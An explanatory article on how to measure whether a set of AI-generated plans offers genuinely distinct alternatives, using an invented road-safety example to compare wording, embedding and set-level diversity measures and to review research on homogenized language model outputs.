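# Measuring whether a set of AI-generated plans offers distinct alternatives

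## What makes two plans different alternatives

A plan set is a group of plans that a person receives together for one decision. An AI system now often drafts the set, and the person picks from it. How much the person decides depends on how much the plans differ in substance. If they are all the same proposal in different words, the system has in effect made the decision. Researchers in automated planning, the branch of AI concerned with programs that work out sequences of actions, were already measuring differences between plans in the 1990s. Language model researchers took up the problem more recently, largely because they worried that the models' answers were too similar.

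Drexler, of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, proposes a way of using powerful AI in which generative models produce diverse plans on request, independent critics help people compare them, and most of the plans are discarded. The attraction is that humans control the direction of the work and can read a plan before anyone acts on it. Drexler considers producing diverse plans a natural task for generative models. That may be right about what such models can do, but a city council with five plans still has to find out whether those five are diverse.

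The options on a list affect what people choose. In the experiment behind *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins* (2025), people weighing a difficult life decision met AI-generated avatars of their future selves. When the system suggested a third option of its own, 20.0% of participants chose it, compared with 2.7% in the control group. An avatar of one's future self is presumably more persuasive than a line in a list, so the sevenfold difference is not a reliable estimate for ordinary plan sets. Still, some participants chose an option they had not been considering.

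### How a language model produces several plans

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. To write a reply, the program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Because each draw involves chance, the same request usually produces a different text each time. Running the request many times is called repeated sampling. Raising a setting called temperature evens out the probabilities and makes the texts more varied, and lowering it makes them less varied. A user can also put the request to five different models, or ask one model for five plans in a single reply. In a single reply, the text the model uses to write the fourth plan includes the first three.

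Five responses sampled from a model may not be five different plans. The randomness is in the choice of tokens, and the same proposal for speed cameras can be worded in many ways.

Training further narrows the range of answers a model gives. In pretraining, developers train the model to predict text from a very large collection, much of it from the public internet. They then tune it on examples of instructions with good answers, and after that, usually, on ranked answers and on tasks whose results a program can check. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests after each stage of tuning. They found that the answers already read like paraphrases of each other after the first stage, when the model is tuned on instructions.

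Fortier and colleagues tested whether the tuning had caused this by adding a single odd metaphor, in which time is a sandwich, to the tuning data of a fairly small model. The model still chose a river most often when asked for a metaphor about time, in 48% of samples. It adopted the sandwich metaphor only after five to seven repetitions. Fortier and colleagues conclude that the preference was latent from pretraining and that tuning reveals and amplifies it. Their preliminary analysis found that a phrase's frequency in the training text does not by itself predict the favourite. A metaphor is much smaller than a plan for a city, so this result is only a reason to suspect that the same is true of plans.

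Asking several companies' models may not help much either. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) studies forecasting errors that GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini share, and offers three possible reasons for them: the companies train on overlapping parts of the internet, tune with similar human feedback, and use similar architectures. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to name a tree, and 95% of the answers were "oak". However, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) caution in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that much of the similarity researchers measure in longer answers comes from answering the same prompt.

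### Five plans to cut road deaths

Suppose a city asks an AI system for five plans to cut road deaths and gets the set below. The example, including the ways the plans might fail, is invented.

| Plan | Approach | Implied problem | Fails if |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Speed cameras | Enforce speed limits | Drivers go too fast | A court bars automated fines |
| B. "Smart enforcement corridors" (the same cameras) | Enforce speed limits | Drivers go too fast | A court bars automated fines |
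| C. Police patrols against speeding | Enforce speed limits | Drivers go too fast | The police cannot spare the officers |
| D. Rebuilt junctions | Keep road users out of each other's way | The layout makes collisions likely | The building money runs out |
| E. Faster ambulances | Treat the injured sooner | Help arrives too late | Most victims die before any ambulance could reach them |

Plans can differ at five levels: wording, approach, frame, assumptions and consequences.

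A and B differ only in wording. This is surface diversity, meaning variation in wording, format or level of detail that leaves the plan itself unchanged. A council member skimming the headings might well mistake B for a newer and cleverer idea.

The **approach** is the central mechanism through which a plan should reach its goal. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for solutions to mathematics problems. Two solutions can look quite different but follow the same strategy, or share most of their notation but rely on different mathematics. In the road-deaths set, A, B and C share an approach because in all three, drivers slow down to avoid a penalty they expect. One could fairly object that a camera and a police officer are different tools, and Lee and colleagues do count a difference in mathematical tools as a difference in approach.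 The number of approaches in a set depends on how finely they are distinguished, so anyone who reports a number must state the criterion used. If plans are distinguished by their central mechanism, the five plans contain three approaches.

A **frame** is a plan's implied account of what the problem is, what causes it and what would count as solving it. The table shows three frames, which locate the problem in drivers, in road layout and in medical care. At a broader level, they look like one frame. Streetsblog NYC's *Driving as a Risk Factor* (2022) contrasts an old view, that car travel is safe overall and safety programmes target special risks, with a new view, that driving is itself dangerous and reducing it is the way to make people safer. All five plans fit the old view.

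**Assumptions** are the claims that have to be true for a plan to work. Some apply to only one plan, such as E, which needs victims who live long enough for a faster ambulance to help. A shared assumption is one that every plan in the set needs, even if none of them states it. Here, the shared assumption is that the amount of driving stays about the same. If the cameras cut deaths per kilometre by 10% but the kilometres driven grow by 20%, deaths rise by 8% (0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08). The same calculation applies to the junctions and the ambulances.

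Finally, plans can differ in their **consequences**, such as how many lives they save, what they cost, who pays and who is inconvenienced. A plan's approach only loosely determines its consequences. A and C share a mechanism, but patrols require officers every year and involve roadside stops, while cameras cost money at the start and the fines come by post. A and D work by unrelated mechanisms but might save the same number of lives.

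None of the plans in the set proposes reducing car trips. A decision's option space consists of the approaches one could reasonably consider for it, and an omitted option is a reasonable approach that no plan in the set proposes. There is good reason to count reducing car trips as an omitted option. IIHS's *Safe System success stories*, a collection of case studies from the American road-safety institute, lists three factors that can be changed to reduce serious injuries: exposure (how much people drive), severity (which depends on speed and vehicle mass), and likelihood (how often road users come into conflict). Plans A, B and C address severity, and D mainly addresses likelihood. E addresses none of the three, since it starts after the crash. No plan addresses exposure, although the collection includes cities that have done so, New York with congestion pricing and San Francisco with transit-only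 lanes.

The example is invented, so we can't know why a system would leave it out, but human planners make similar omissions. In Governing's *How a Public Health Approach to Road Safety Could Save Lives*, the researcher Ederer, who helped develop a ranking of safety measures by their effect on public health, says that the most effective strategies lie outside what most traffic engineers consider their job. These include housing and land-use policies that let people drive less. A model that had learned about road safety mainly from traffic engineers' documents might well leave out the same strategies.

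A mayor who weighs all five plans and picks D therefore also accepts the present level of traffic, without ever deciding to. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) makes a similar philosophical argument, mostly about careers and other large life choices. Ji argues that an AI system helps determine which futures look realistic or worth attempting before anyone chooses, so the appearance of a meaningful choice "can arise amid abundant options". On this view, a longer list does not by itself solve the problem, since ten more plans for catching speeding drivers would still give the mayor no choice about the level of traffic.

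### Different for what purpose?

Myers and Lee (1999), in *Generating Qualitatively Different Plans through Metatheoretic Biases*, noted that a planning program can easily produce different plans by making random choices, but the differences may not mean anything to the user. They also noted that users disagree about which differences are meaningful. A budget traveller wants to see itineraries at a range of prices, while a business traveller may want the ones that earn the most frequent-flier points. Five itineraries with different prices but the same points are five alternatives for the budget traveller and arguably only one for the business traveller.

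People also want several plans for different reasons. In *Planning with Partial Preference Models*, Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2011) consider a user whose preferences the planner knows only in part or not at all. The user may know that a short flight matters more than a cheap one, but not how much more. The planner should then offer plans that trade off the user's goals differently, in the hope that one of them suits. The set has to be small because plans take a lot of computation to produce and it is unclear whether anyone could find the right one among many.

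Nguyen and colleagues also describe a user who wants a backup plan. When a program chains several web services together and one of them breaks, it needs another chain that is unlikely to break at the same time. Security analysts want many plans because they do not know what an intruder intends and need to study the attacks that might come, so leaving one out could be a serious mistake.

Each of these users would see different alternatives in the road-deaths set. For a council that has not decided how much money, delay or surveillance it will accept for each life saved, A and C are real alternatives despite their common approach, because cameras and patrols require different sacrifices. For a council that has settled on cameras and wants a fallback, whether C is a distinct plan depends on what might go wrong. If the council is worried about the court case, C would work as a fallback but B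 would not. If it is worried that voters will turn against speed enforcement altogether, only D and E would work, because A, B and C would all fail.

Even when a user's preferences are unclear, a set of plans that differ more is not always better. Myers and Lee distinguish a set that covers the extremes, which suits a user who wants to know the limits of what is possible, from a representative set, in which at least one plan is fairly close to the user's ideal. These aims can conflict. For example, the cheapest and most lavish plans possible are very different from each other, but most councils would want neither.

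A planner does not always have information about which differences the user cares about. When it has none, Nguyen and colleagues compare the plans' own components, such as their actions, and assume that the user is less likely to value two plans equally if they are built differently. This assumption is sensible but can be wrong. For example, a council may care a great deal about who keeps the fines but not at all about which firm supplies the cameras.

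How a language model's plans differ depends a good deal on the prompt. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) notes that earlier methods asked the model for a "different" or "diverse" answer without specifying how it should differ. The paper sorts requests into eight types according to what counts as a meaningful difference. A question with one correct answer calls for no variation, a design problem for different solution strategies, creative writing for different plots or settings, and a request for advice for different views. The city's request is partly a design problem and partly a request for advice, so by this scheme the plans should differ in approach and probably also in frame. The plans above differ somewhat in approach but rather little in frame.

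A single score for "diversity" would hide most of this. Four questions need separate answers:

- How far apart are the plans? A and B are nearly the same plan, A and E are a long way from each other, and where C falls depends on the purpose.
- How many approaches are there? Here there are three, in five plans.
- What do the plans share? All of them need the amount of driving to stay about the same.
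- What is missing? No plan would reduce car trips.

Comparing the plans with one another can largely establish how far apart they are and how many approaches they include. It will not reveal the assumption about traffic, because all the plans share it, or the missing plan, because it is not in the set.

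## Comparing the wording and embeddings of plans

The easiest way to look for duplicates in a set of plans is to have a program compare them two at a time. The program can count the phrases that two plans share, or it can compare their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that texts with similar content get similar numbers. Either method takes seconds and needs no expert. However, both respond to differences in wording as well as to differences between the plans themselves, and a reader can't tell from a single score which of the two it reflects.

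### Counting shared phrases

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, and a run of two is a bigram. To find the bigram distance between two texts, a program lists the bigrams in each text, counts how many are on both lists, and divides by the number that are on at least one:

bigram distance = 1 − (bigrams in both texts ÷ bigrams in either text)

Two texts with exactly the same bigrams have a distance of 0, and two with no bigram in common have a distance of 1.

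Suppose the AI system sums up four of its plans for cutting road deaths in a sentence each:

- A. Install speed cameras on main roads and fine drivers who exceed the limit.
- B. Create smart enforcement corridors on main roads, with automatic penalties for speeding.
- C. Put police patrols on main roads and fine drivers who exceed the limit.
- D. Rebuild the junctions on main roads and separate drivers who turn from pedestrians who cross.

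A and C contain 12 bigrams each and share nine of them (everything from "on main" to "the limit"). Together they contain 15 distinct bigrams, so the distance is 1 − 9/15, or 0.40. The same calculation gives the distances for the other pairs.

| Pair | Bigrams in both | Bigrams in either | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (same plan, reworded) | 2 | 21 | 0.90 |
| A and C (cameras, patrols) | 9 | 15 | 0.40 |
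| B and C (cameras, patrols) | 2 | 21 | 0.90 |
| A and D (cameras, junctions) | 4 | 22 | 0.82 |

A and B are the same plan in different words, but by this measure they are more than twice as far apart as A and C. Even the plan to rebuild junctions is closer to the original camera plan than the reworded camera plan is. These examples are short, made-up sentences, and the distances would probably be less extreme for plans of several pages. But the formula doesn't take into account what a plan proposes, so thorough rewording can make the same plan look new.

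Self-BLEU applies a similar idea to a whole set at once. BLEU is a score from machine translation research. It reflects how many of the n-grams in a translation, usually runs of one to four words, also occur in reference translations, with a penalty for translations that are too short. For Self-BLEU, a program takes each text in the set in turn, uses all the others as its references, and averages the results:

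Self-BLEU = (BLEU of plan 1 against the rest + … + BLEU of plan N against the rest) ÷ N

Lee and colleagues tested several of these measures on solutions to mathematics problems. Because a high Self-BLEU value means repetition, they use 1 minus Self-BLEU as the diversity score.

A simplified version that counts only bigrams can be worked out by hand. If the set contains only A and C, nine of the 12 bigrams in each plan occur in the other, so both plans score 0.75 and the set's diversity is 0.25. If B is added, A and C still score 0.75 because B adds no new matches, but B scores only 2/11, or 0.18. The average falls to 0.56, so diversity rises by about three-quarters, to 0.44, even though B duplicates a plan already in the set.

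Self-BLEU also depends on the size of the set. Every extra plan gives the others more phrases to match, so ten plans tend to look more repetitive than five plans from the same source. Self-BLEU comparisons are therefore safest between sets of equal size.

### Comparing embeddings

An embedding model turns a text of any length into a list with a fixed number of values, often a thousand or more. The list describes an arrow in a space with that many dimensions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows point in the same direction. The program multiplies the two lists together value by value, adds up the products, and divides by the lengths of the arrows:

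cosine similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

cosine distance = 1 − cosine similarity

If embeddings had only two values, texts with embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3) would have a cosine similarity of (12 + 12) ÷ (5 × 5), or 0.96. Texts with embeddings (3, 4) and (4, −3) would have a similarity of 0.

Embedding models have an advantage over n-grams because they learn from large amounts of text that different words can have similar meanings. An embedding model should place "automatic penalties for speeding" near "fine drivers who exceed the limit", even though the phrases share no words. A and B should therefore be much closer by embedding distance than by bigram distance.

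A and C would probably be close too, since both propose punishing speeding on main roads. Whether they should count as one plan depends on the council's purpose, which is not an input to the formula. D might also be fairly close to A, because both are short city proposals about road safety. It is therefore not obvious how close two plans must be to count as the same, and most of the argument about embeddings is over that threshold.

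### A test on mathematical solutions

Mathematics is convenient for testing these measures because a problem often has several valid solutions, and people with some training can tell whether two of them work in the same way. Lee and colleagues chose 80 pairs of correct, model-written solutions, four pairs for each of 20 problems from a standard collection. They provisionally labeled half the pairs as using the same approach and half as using different approaches. Seventeen annotators, all with at least a bachelor's degree in an engineering-related field, then judged the pairs without seeing those labels, with two annotators per pair. The researchers asked them to consider the mathematical tools, how the solution sets up the problem, and its viewpoint, such as coordinates or pure geometry.

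The two annotators agreed on 80% of the pairs, and the researchers settled the rest. That is decent but not overwhelming, since two people flipping coins would agree on about half. Agreement was 91% in algebra but only 67% in geometry and in counting and probability, so the standard for judging the measures is rather uncertain in those two subjects.

Bigram distance and cosine distance were both large for some pairs of solutions that shared an approach and small for some pairs that didn't. In one case, two solutions relied on the same property of a quadratic equation but did the algebra differently, while a third used a different method with similar notation. By both measures, the two solutions that shared a method were farther apart than a pair that didn't.

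Lee and colleagues trace the mistakes to two confounds. One is shared scaffolding, the material that most solutions to a problem contain whatever their approach, such as restated conditions, routine setup and answer formatting. They measured it by calculating, for each word in a solution, the share of other correct solutions to the same problem that also used the word, then averaging over the words. The median problem had an overlap of 61%, and both measures were substantially worse at telling approaches apart on problems above the median. If most of the text in two solutions is the same whatever the approach, the part that reflects the approach has little effect on the total.

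The other confound is paraphrase. Lee and colleagues rewrote solutions without changing the approach, first with small local changes (writing *y = mx + b* as *mx − y + b = 0*, for example) and then with a different style of presentation as well. The small changes alone moved same-approach pairs farther apart than pairs of original solutions with different approaches. Changing the presentation as well added little distance.

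Comparing wording or embeddings understates the difference between solutions that share scaffolding and overstates the difference between paraphrases of the same solution. Adjusting the threshold for calling two texts different can't fix both errors, because a stricter threshold misses more real differences and a looser one counts more paraphrases as distinct.

### Telling two approaches from three

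A measure may not need to judge every pair of plans correctly to be useful, as long as it gives a higher score to a set with more approaches. Lee and colleagues tested whether measures do this on a much larger collection of 469 problems, each with at least three workable approaches. A judge model sorted the correct solutions to each problem by approach. The researchers then drew two sets of four solutions, with exactly one more approach in one set than in the other, and checked whether a measure scored the more varied set higher. They repeated this 500 times per problem. A measure's concordance is the share of these comparisons it ranks correctly, and guessing would give 50%.

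The measures did well at telling a set with one approach from a set with two, but much worse at telling two approaches from three, or three from four. This was true of bigram distance, Self-BLEU, cosine distance and two measures designed for mathematics, one that counts distinct equations and another that compares solutions step by step. The pattern also held with other embedding models, with sets of six, and on harder, olympiad-level problems.

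Arithmetic probably explains part of the drop. Four solutions form six pairs. If all four solutions use the same approach, no pairs differ in approach. If two solutions use one approach and two use another, four pairs differ. With three approaches, five pairs differ, and with four approaches, all six do. Adding a third or fourth approach therefore changes an average over the pairs only a quarter as much as adding the second, and differences in wording can easily hide a change that small.

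Lee and colleagues attribute the failures more to the distances themselves than to the averaging, because the measures also often misranked just two pairs, one with the same approach and one with different approaches. Both explanations can be true, since a noisy measure may well detect a change in four pairs but not in one.

Of the distances tested on single pairs of solutions, cosine distance between embeddings did worst for all three models that wrote the solutions, and bigram distance did best for two of them. This is a little surprising, since people usually choose embeddings to compare meaning rather than wording. Perhaps an embedding mostly captures a text's topic, which is the same for all solutions to a problem.

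These results mean that a user can use a low average distance as a sign that five plans are all the same idea. But the road-deaths set already contains three approaches, and the measures did badly on the kind of question a council would ask next, which is whether a different prompt would yield four.

### From mathematics to plans

Lee and colleagues limit their conclusions to mathematics and suggest that open-ended planning may need a different notion of what counts as an approach. There are reasons to expect the measures to do either better or worse on plans than on mathematics.

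Comparing wording or embeddings has an advantage with plans, because a plan's vocabulary is more closely tied to its approach than a mathematical solution's is. A plan for faster ambulances has to mention ambulances, which a plan for speed cameras doesn't need to do. Two solutions to an equation may use the same symbols even when their methods differ. In the example, plan E would probably differ most from the other four by almost any measure.

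Plans have plenty of scaffolding too. An AI system that drafts five plans tends to give each one a summary, a timeline, a budget and a list of risks, and each will mention the city and its road deaths. Plans are also easier to reword than algebra, because the same proposal can be phrased in so many ways. And people would probably agree less often about what counts as the same approach, given that even trained annotators agreed on only two-thirds of the geometry pairs. The two confounds very likely apply to plans, but we won't know how often they cause mistakes until someone runs the same test on plans.

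Schaeffer and colleagues tested how well cosine similarity predicts whether two answers have the same main idea, using short answers to 15 open-ended prompts rather than plans. A language model labeled the main idea in each answer. A random pair of answers with the same idea had a higher similarity than a random pair with different ideas about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Schaeffer and colleagues call cosine similarity a modest predictor, which seems fair.

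Tevet and Berant (2021) compared automatic measures of diversity with human judgments. Cosine similarity between embeddings was the best automatic measure of diversity in content, but it still did worse than human raters. All the measures that used neural networks did even worse on a subset of texts whose form was equally varied whether or not their content was, because some of their apparent sensitivity to content had been sensitivity to form.

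### The Artificial Hivemind dispute

Suppose two plans have a cosine similarity of 0.75. Whether that is high depends on the baseline similarity, which is how similar two different plans for the same request would normally be. Researchers who use different baselines can reach very different conclusions from the same data.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how much language models repeat themselves and each other. They collected open-ended requests from real users, had many models answer a selection of them 50 times each, and compared the embeddings of the answers. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Randomly paired answers to different requests had similarities of only 0.1 to 0.2. Jiang and colleagues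 concluded that models converge on the same ideas and warned that people who read enough of these answers might come to think more alike.

Schaeffer and colleagues reanalysed answers that Jiang and colleagues had shared from 43 of the models. They confirmed that answers to different requests have a median similarity of about 0.11, but argued that this is the wrong comparison. It pairs, for example, an advertisement for an invented religion with a description of what would happen if the air contained twice as much oxygen. Any two sensible answers to the same request will be more alike than that, if only because they share a subject. By this standard, five excellent and quite different plans for cutting road deaths would look like near-copies.

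Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as a metaphor of time as a river and one of time as a thief. To identify different ideas, they used an algorithm to group the answers to 50 requests by their embeddings, then compared answers from different groups. For 15 requests, a language model read 100 answers to each and labelled each answer's main idea.

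| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different requests | about 0.11 | about 0.05% |
| Same request, different groups of embeddings | 0.72 | 32% |
| Same request, different labelled ideas | 0.70 | 20% |

Grouping plans by their embeddings is partly circular, because the same embeddings determine both the groups and the similarities. The labels avoid this, but they depend on how finely the labeller distinguishes ideas. If the labeller splits one idea into two, some pairs that share an idea will count as different and raise the baseline. The two methods give nearly the same median, which is reassuring, and both put the baseline far above 0.11.

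A fifth to a third of the pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8. Treating every pair of plans above 0.8 as duplicates could therefore discard many real alternatives.

The baseline also varies widely between requests. Under the grouping method, the typical similarity of answers with different ideas ranged from 0.26 for one request to 0.90 for another. This may be the most important result for comparing plans, because it rules out a universal threshold. Two plans with a similarity of 0.75 could be unusually similar for one request and unusually different for another.

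### What survives of the effect

Jiang and colleagues reported that 61.2% of pairs of answers to the same request had a similarity above 0.8, even under a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is 1.9 times the share among pairs expressing different ideas when the embeddings define the ideas, and 3.1 times when the labels do. The answers are therefore more similar than the shared request can explain, though the excess is much smaller than the comparison with unrelated answers suggested, and Schaeffer and colleagues do not conclude that models are diverse.

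The stricter baseline also has a weakness because it consists entirely of answers by models. If all models write in a similar style, that style makes answers with different ideas more similar, which sets the baseline too high. Schaeffer and colleagues checked this as far as they could. Two answers by the same model to different requests were hardly more alike (0.111) than answers by two different models (0.109), so style alone seems to add almost nothing to similarity when the subjects differ. It might still add to similarity when the subject is the same.

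Schaeffer and colleagues also dispute the best-known example in the original study. Jiang and colleagues had 25 models write metaphors about time and reported that the answers formed "just two primary clusters", one around rivers and one around weavers. Their evidence was a two-dimensional plot of the embeddings. In a similar experiment with 15 newer models, Schaeffer and colleagues found that such a plot keeps only 25% to 41% of the variation, depending on the topic and the embedding model, and that three clustering methods all found more than two groups. They then had a language model label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, a sculptor in 18.4% and a weaver in 13.6%, and many other images appeared less often. (The shares add up to more than 100% because some answers offered several metaphors.) In Jiang and colleagues' data, rivers appeared in 90.2%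 of the answers and weaving in only 3.3%.

If anything, a pool in which nine answers in ten mention a river is more concentrated than one with two equal clusters. But it also contains many other metaphors, which someone could pick out. Average similarity doesn't show this. For example, a set of five plans might contain four camera schemes and one plan that closes the centre to cars. If the camera schemes are 0.90 similar to each other and 0.65 similar to the fifth plan, the average over the ten pairs is 0.80. Five moderately different enforcement schemes, each 0.80 similar to the others, have the same average, so a council that wanted to know which set it had couldn't tell from the average.

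Another of the original statistics has a related problem. Jiang and colleagues pooled 50 answers from each of 25 models and found that the 50 most similar answers came from about eight models on average. One would expect them to come from a single model if every model had its own way of answering, and Schaeffer and colleagues calculated that 50 answers drawn at random would come from about 22. Eight lies between complete separation and complete mixing, and nobody knows what the number would be for 25 truly diverse writers.

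### Comparing models with people

Human answers to the same requests are missing. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some in a small pilot but suspected that most participants had used a language model.

Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, avoided this problem by using OpenAssistant, an existing collection of chat messages written by volunteers. They selected 390 requests, 30 in each of 13 languages, each answered by about three people. Then they had 23 models answer each request 50 times and compared all the answers using the same embedding model that Jiang and colleagues used.

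| Answers to the same request from | Mean cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Different people | 0.657 |
| Different models | 0.750 |
| One model, sampled repeatedly | 0.857 |

The fairest comparison is between different people and different models, and the models' answers are more alike than the people's by 0.093. The gap more than doubles when people are compared with a single model, but a single model is in a sense one author, and a person can't answer the same question 50 times afresh. Davey and colleagues defend that comparison because people hear from many other people but may all consult the same model. The lower two rows also matter to someone requesting plans. On all 390 requests, answers from different models were less alike than repeated answers from one model, so asking several models seems to add some variety, at least as embeddings measure it.

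Davey and colleagues checked the gap between people and single models without using embeddings. They counted shared four-character sequences, a method that also works for Chinese and Japanese, which are written without spaces between words. They compared answers in pairs because a count over the whole pool would depend on the number of answers, and they had 50 from each model but only about three from people. The overlap was 0.275 between answers from the same model and 0.133 between answers from different people.

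The models' answers were also four times as long as the human ones, averaging 2,337 characters against 585. Cutting every answer to 500 characters hardly changed the overlaps, but it shortened 80% of the models' answers and only 38% of the human ones. The comparison was therefore mostly between the openings of long model answers and complete, short human ones. Those openings may well be the most repetitive part, because model answers often start by restating the question.

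The study is also limited to open-weight models, which anyone can download, so it leaves out the leading commercial ones. It uses one sampling setting throughout, and its comparison between different models and different people relies on a single embedding model. A more serious problem for plans is that three volunteers will differ in style, length and care as well as in ideas, and all of those differences lower the similarity of their answers. People's ideas may be more varied, but their lower similarity score doesn't establish that. The volunteers were also answering chat requests, and a panel of traffic engineers might give much more uniform answers.

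A large distance between texts can reflect incoherence rather than useful variety. Of the 253 pairs of models, 245 were more alike than people were. All eight exceptions involved one of two very small models that had produced incoherent text in some languages. Incoherent texts differ greatly from one another, so both bigrams and embeddings can make them look varied.

### Setting a baseline for a plan set

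The right baseline depends on the question. If the question is whether AI systems offer less variety than people do, the baseline should be human plans for the same request, preferably of similar length and format. Judging whether two plans in a set are the same requires examples of plans known to be the same and plans known to be different, all written for that request. Human plans are less necessary here because the user only wants to tell the plans in the set apart.

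For the road-deaths set, someone could proceed like this:

1. Take one plan, such as the speed cameras, and write several versions that change only the wording. Their similarities show how alike two copies of the same plan are.
2. Collect several plans that people familiar with the subject agree are different, such as cameras, rebuilt junctions and faster ambulances, and put them in the same format. Their similarities give the baseline.
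3. Compute the similarities in the set under examination with the same embedding model, and compare them with both ranges.

The embedding model must stay the same because each model has its own scale. The human answers that averaged 0.657 in the study by Davey and colleagues averaged 0.727 under a different embedding model. The format should also stay the same because scaffolding caused problems for the measures in mathematics. Removing the restated request and the standard headings before the comparison would probably help too, but this has not been tested.

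Suppose the rewordings have similarities between 0.84 and 0.93, and the plans that people consider different have similarities between 0.68 and 0.86. A pair at 0.91 is then probably a duplicate, and a pair at 0.72 is probably not. A pair at 0.85 could be either, so somebody has to read the two plans. If the ranges overlap almost completely, the measure is useless for this request, so it is worth checking the overlap first.

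Correcting for the baseline with a formula gives a better idea of how remarkable a similarity is, but it does not change the order of the pairs within one request. One simple version divides the similarity above the baseline by the most it could be, (s − b) ÷ (1 − b), where s is the similarity of the pair and b is the baseline. A pair at 0.80 scores 0.78 against a baseline of 0.11, but only 0.29 against a baseline of 0.72. If the measure places cameras closer to junctions than to "smart enforcement corridors", it will still do so after the correction.

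A few examples per request are also weak evidence for choosing a threshold. Schaeffer and colleagues call for a larger study in which people judge how similar many answers to realistic open-ended requests are to each other. Researchers would then test which measures, at which thresholds, match those judgments. Schaeffer and colleagues know of no such study on the scale of current claims about how similar models are.

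Comparing wording and embeddings isn't worth the trouble for five plans, because a council member can read all ten pairs in less time than it takes to write the rewordings. With 100 plans there are 4,950 pairs, and a rough measure with a sensible baseline can pick out the likely duplicates for a person to check.

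## Turning pairwise differences into a score for the whole set

Five plans make ten pairs, each with its own similarity value. Researchers usually reduce these ten values to a single score so they can compare the sets that two prompts or two models produce. There are several formulas for doing this, and the choice of formula can change which set scores as more diverse.

In the road-deaths example, suppose two plans have a similarity of 1 if they share an approach and 0 if they don't. The speed cameras (A), the "smart enforcement corridors" (B) and the police patrols (C) then count as identical, while the rebuilt junctions (D) and the faster ambulances (E) each have a similarity of 0 to every other plan. The distance between two plans is 1 minus their similarity.

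### Mean distance, smallest distance and counts

The most common score is the mean pairwise distance. Three of the ten pairs have a distance of 0 (A and B, A and C, B and C) and the other seven have a distance of 1, so the mean is 0.7.

Ecologists use a close relative called Rao's quadratic entropy. It is the expected distance between two individuals picked at random from a community, where the same individual can come up twice:

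Rao's quadratic entropy = sum of pᵢ × pⱼ × dᵢⱼ over all i and j

Here pᵢ is the share of the community belonging to kind i, and dᵢⱼ is the distance between kinds i and j. In a set of five plans, each plan has a share of 1/5. The calculation includes each plan's distance from itself, which is 0, and this lowers the result to 14/25, or 0.56.

Another option is the smallest distance between any two plans. This score depends only on the closest pair, so it is high only when the set has no near-duplicates. The road-deaths set scores 0 because A and B are the same plan, and it would still score 0 if the other plans were extremely varied.

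One can also count the kinds of plan, which gives 3 here. If similarity is a matter of degree, one way to count is to find the largest group of plans that all differ from one another by more than some threshold. *Measuring Diversity* (Mironov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) points out that the result depends heavily on the threshold. If it is too high, every set scores 1, and if it is too low, the score is the number of plans left after removing exact duplicates.

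### Effective numbers and the Vendi score

Mean distance is a poor measure of how many different plans a set contains. If someone deletes 90 plans from a set of 100 wholly different ones, the mean distance stays at 1, and Rao's quadratic entropy falls only from 0.99 to 0.90. The effective number, which is the number of equally common, wholly different items that would give the same entropy, falls from 100 to 10. Jost argues in *Entropy and diversity* that the usual entropies are not themselves diversities and that ecologists should convert them to effective numbers.

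Leinster and Cobbold (2012), in *Measuring diversity*, give a family of effective numbers that take similarity into account. They first calculate each item's ordinariness, which is its average similarity to everything in the set, including itself. A, B and C each have an ordinariness of 0.6, and D and E each have 0.2. The average is 0.44, and one member of the family is 1 divided by that average, or 2.27. Rao's quadratic entropy, which is 0.56 for this set, converts to the same effective number, since 1 ÷ (1 − 0.56) is 2.27.

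Machine learning researchers more often use the Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted from ecology and quantum physics. To compute it:

1. Put the similarities in a square table with a row and a column for each plan, and 1s on the diagonal.
2. Divide every entry by the number of plans.
3. Find the table's eigenvalues. These are numbers that add up to 1 and describe how the set is spread over independent directions. If all the plans are identical, one eigenvalue is 1 and the rest are 0.
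4. Compute the entropy of the eigenvalues, which is larger when they are more equal, and raise *e* to that power.

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (Pasarkar and Dieng, 2023) proves that when plans within each group are identical and plans in different groups have nothing in common, the nonzero eigenvalues are the groups' shares of the set. For the road-deaths set, these shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, which gives a Vendi score of 2.59. The score is below 3, the number of groups, because three of the five plans take the same approach.

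Friedman and Dieng also object that mean distance doesn't show whether features vary independently. Suppose plans can differ in approach (cameras or junctions) and in who pays (drivers or the city), and that two plans that match on only one of these have a similarity of 0.5. One set has two copies of a camera plan that drivers pay for and two copies of a junction plan that the city pays for. Another set has one plan for each of the four combinations. The mean distance is 0.67 for both sets, but the Vendi score is 2.00 for the first and 2.83 for the second. A council would surely prefer the second set, because it could choose the approach and the payer separately.

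### What a sixth plan does to each score

Suppose the AI system adds a sixth plan. It could be a copy of the camera plan, a copy of the junction plan, or something new, such as an information campaign about speeding, turning at junctions and first aid. Suppose the campaign has a similarity of 0.5 to each of the five existing plans.

| Set | Mean distance | Smallest distance | Kinds | Vendi score |
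|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, D and E only | 1.00 | 1 | 3 | 3.00 |
| All five plans | 0.70 | 0 | 3 | 2.59 |
| Five plans and a copy of A | 0.60 | 0 | 3 | 2.38 |
| Five plans and a copy of D | 0.73 | 0 | 3 | 2.75 |
| Five plans and the campaign | 0.63 | 0 | 4 | 2.89 |

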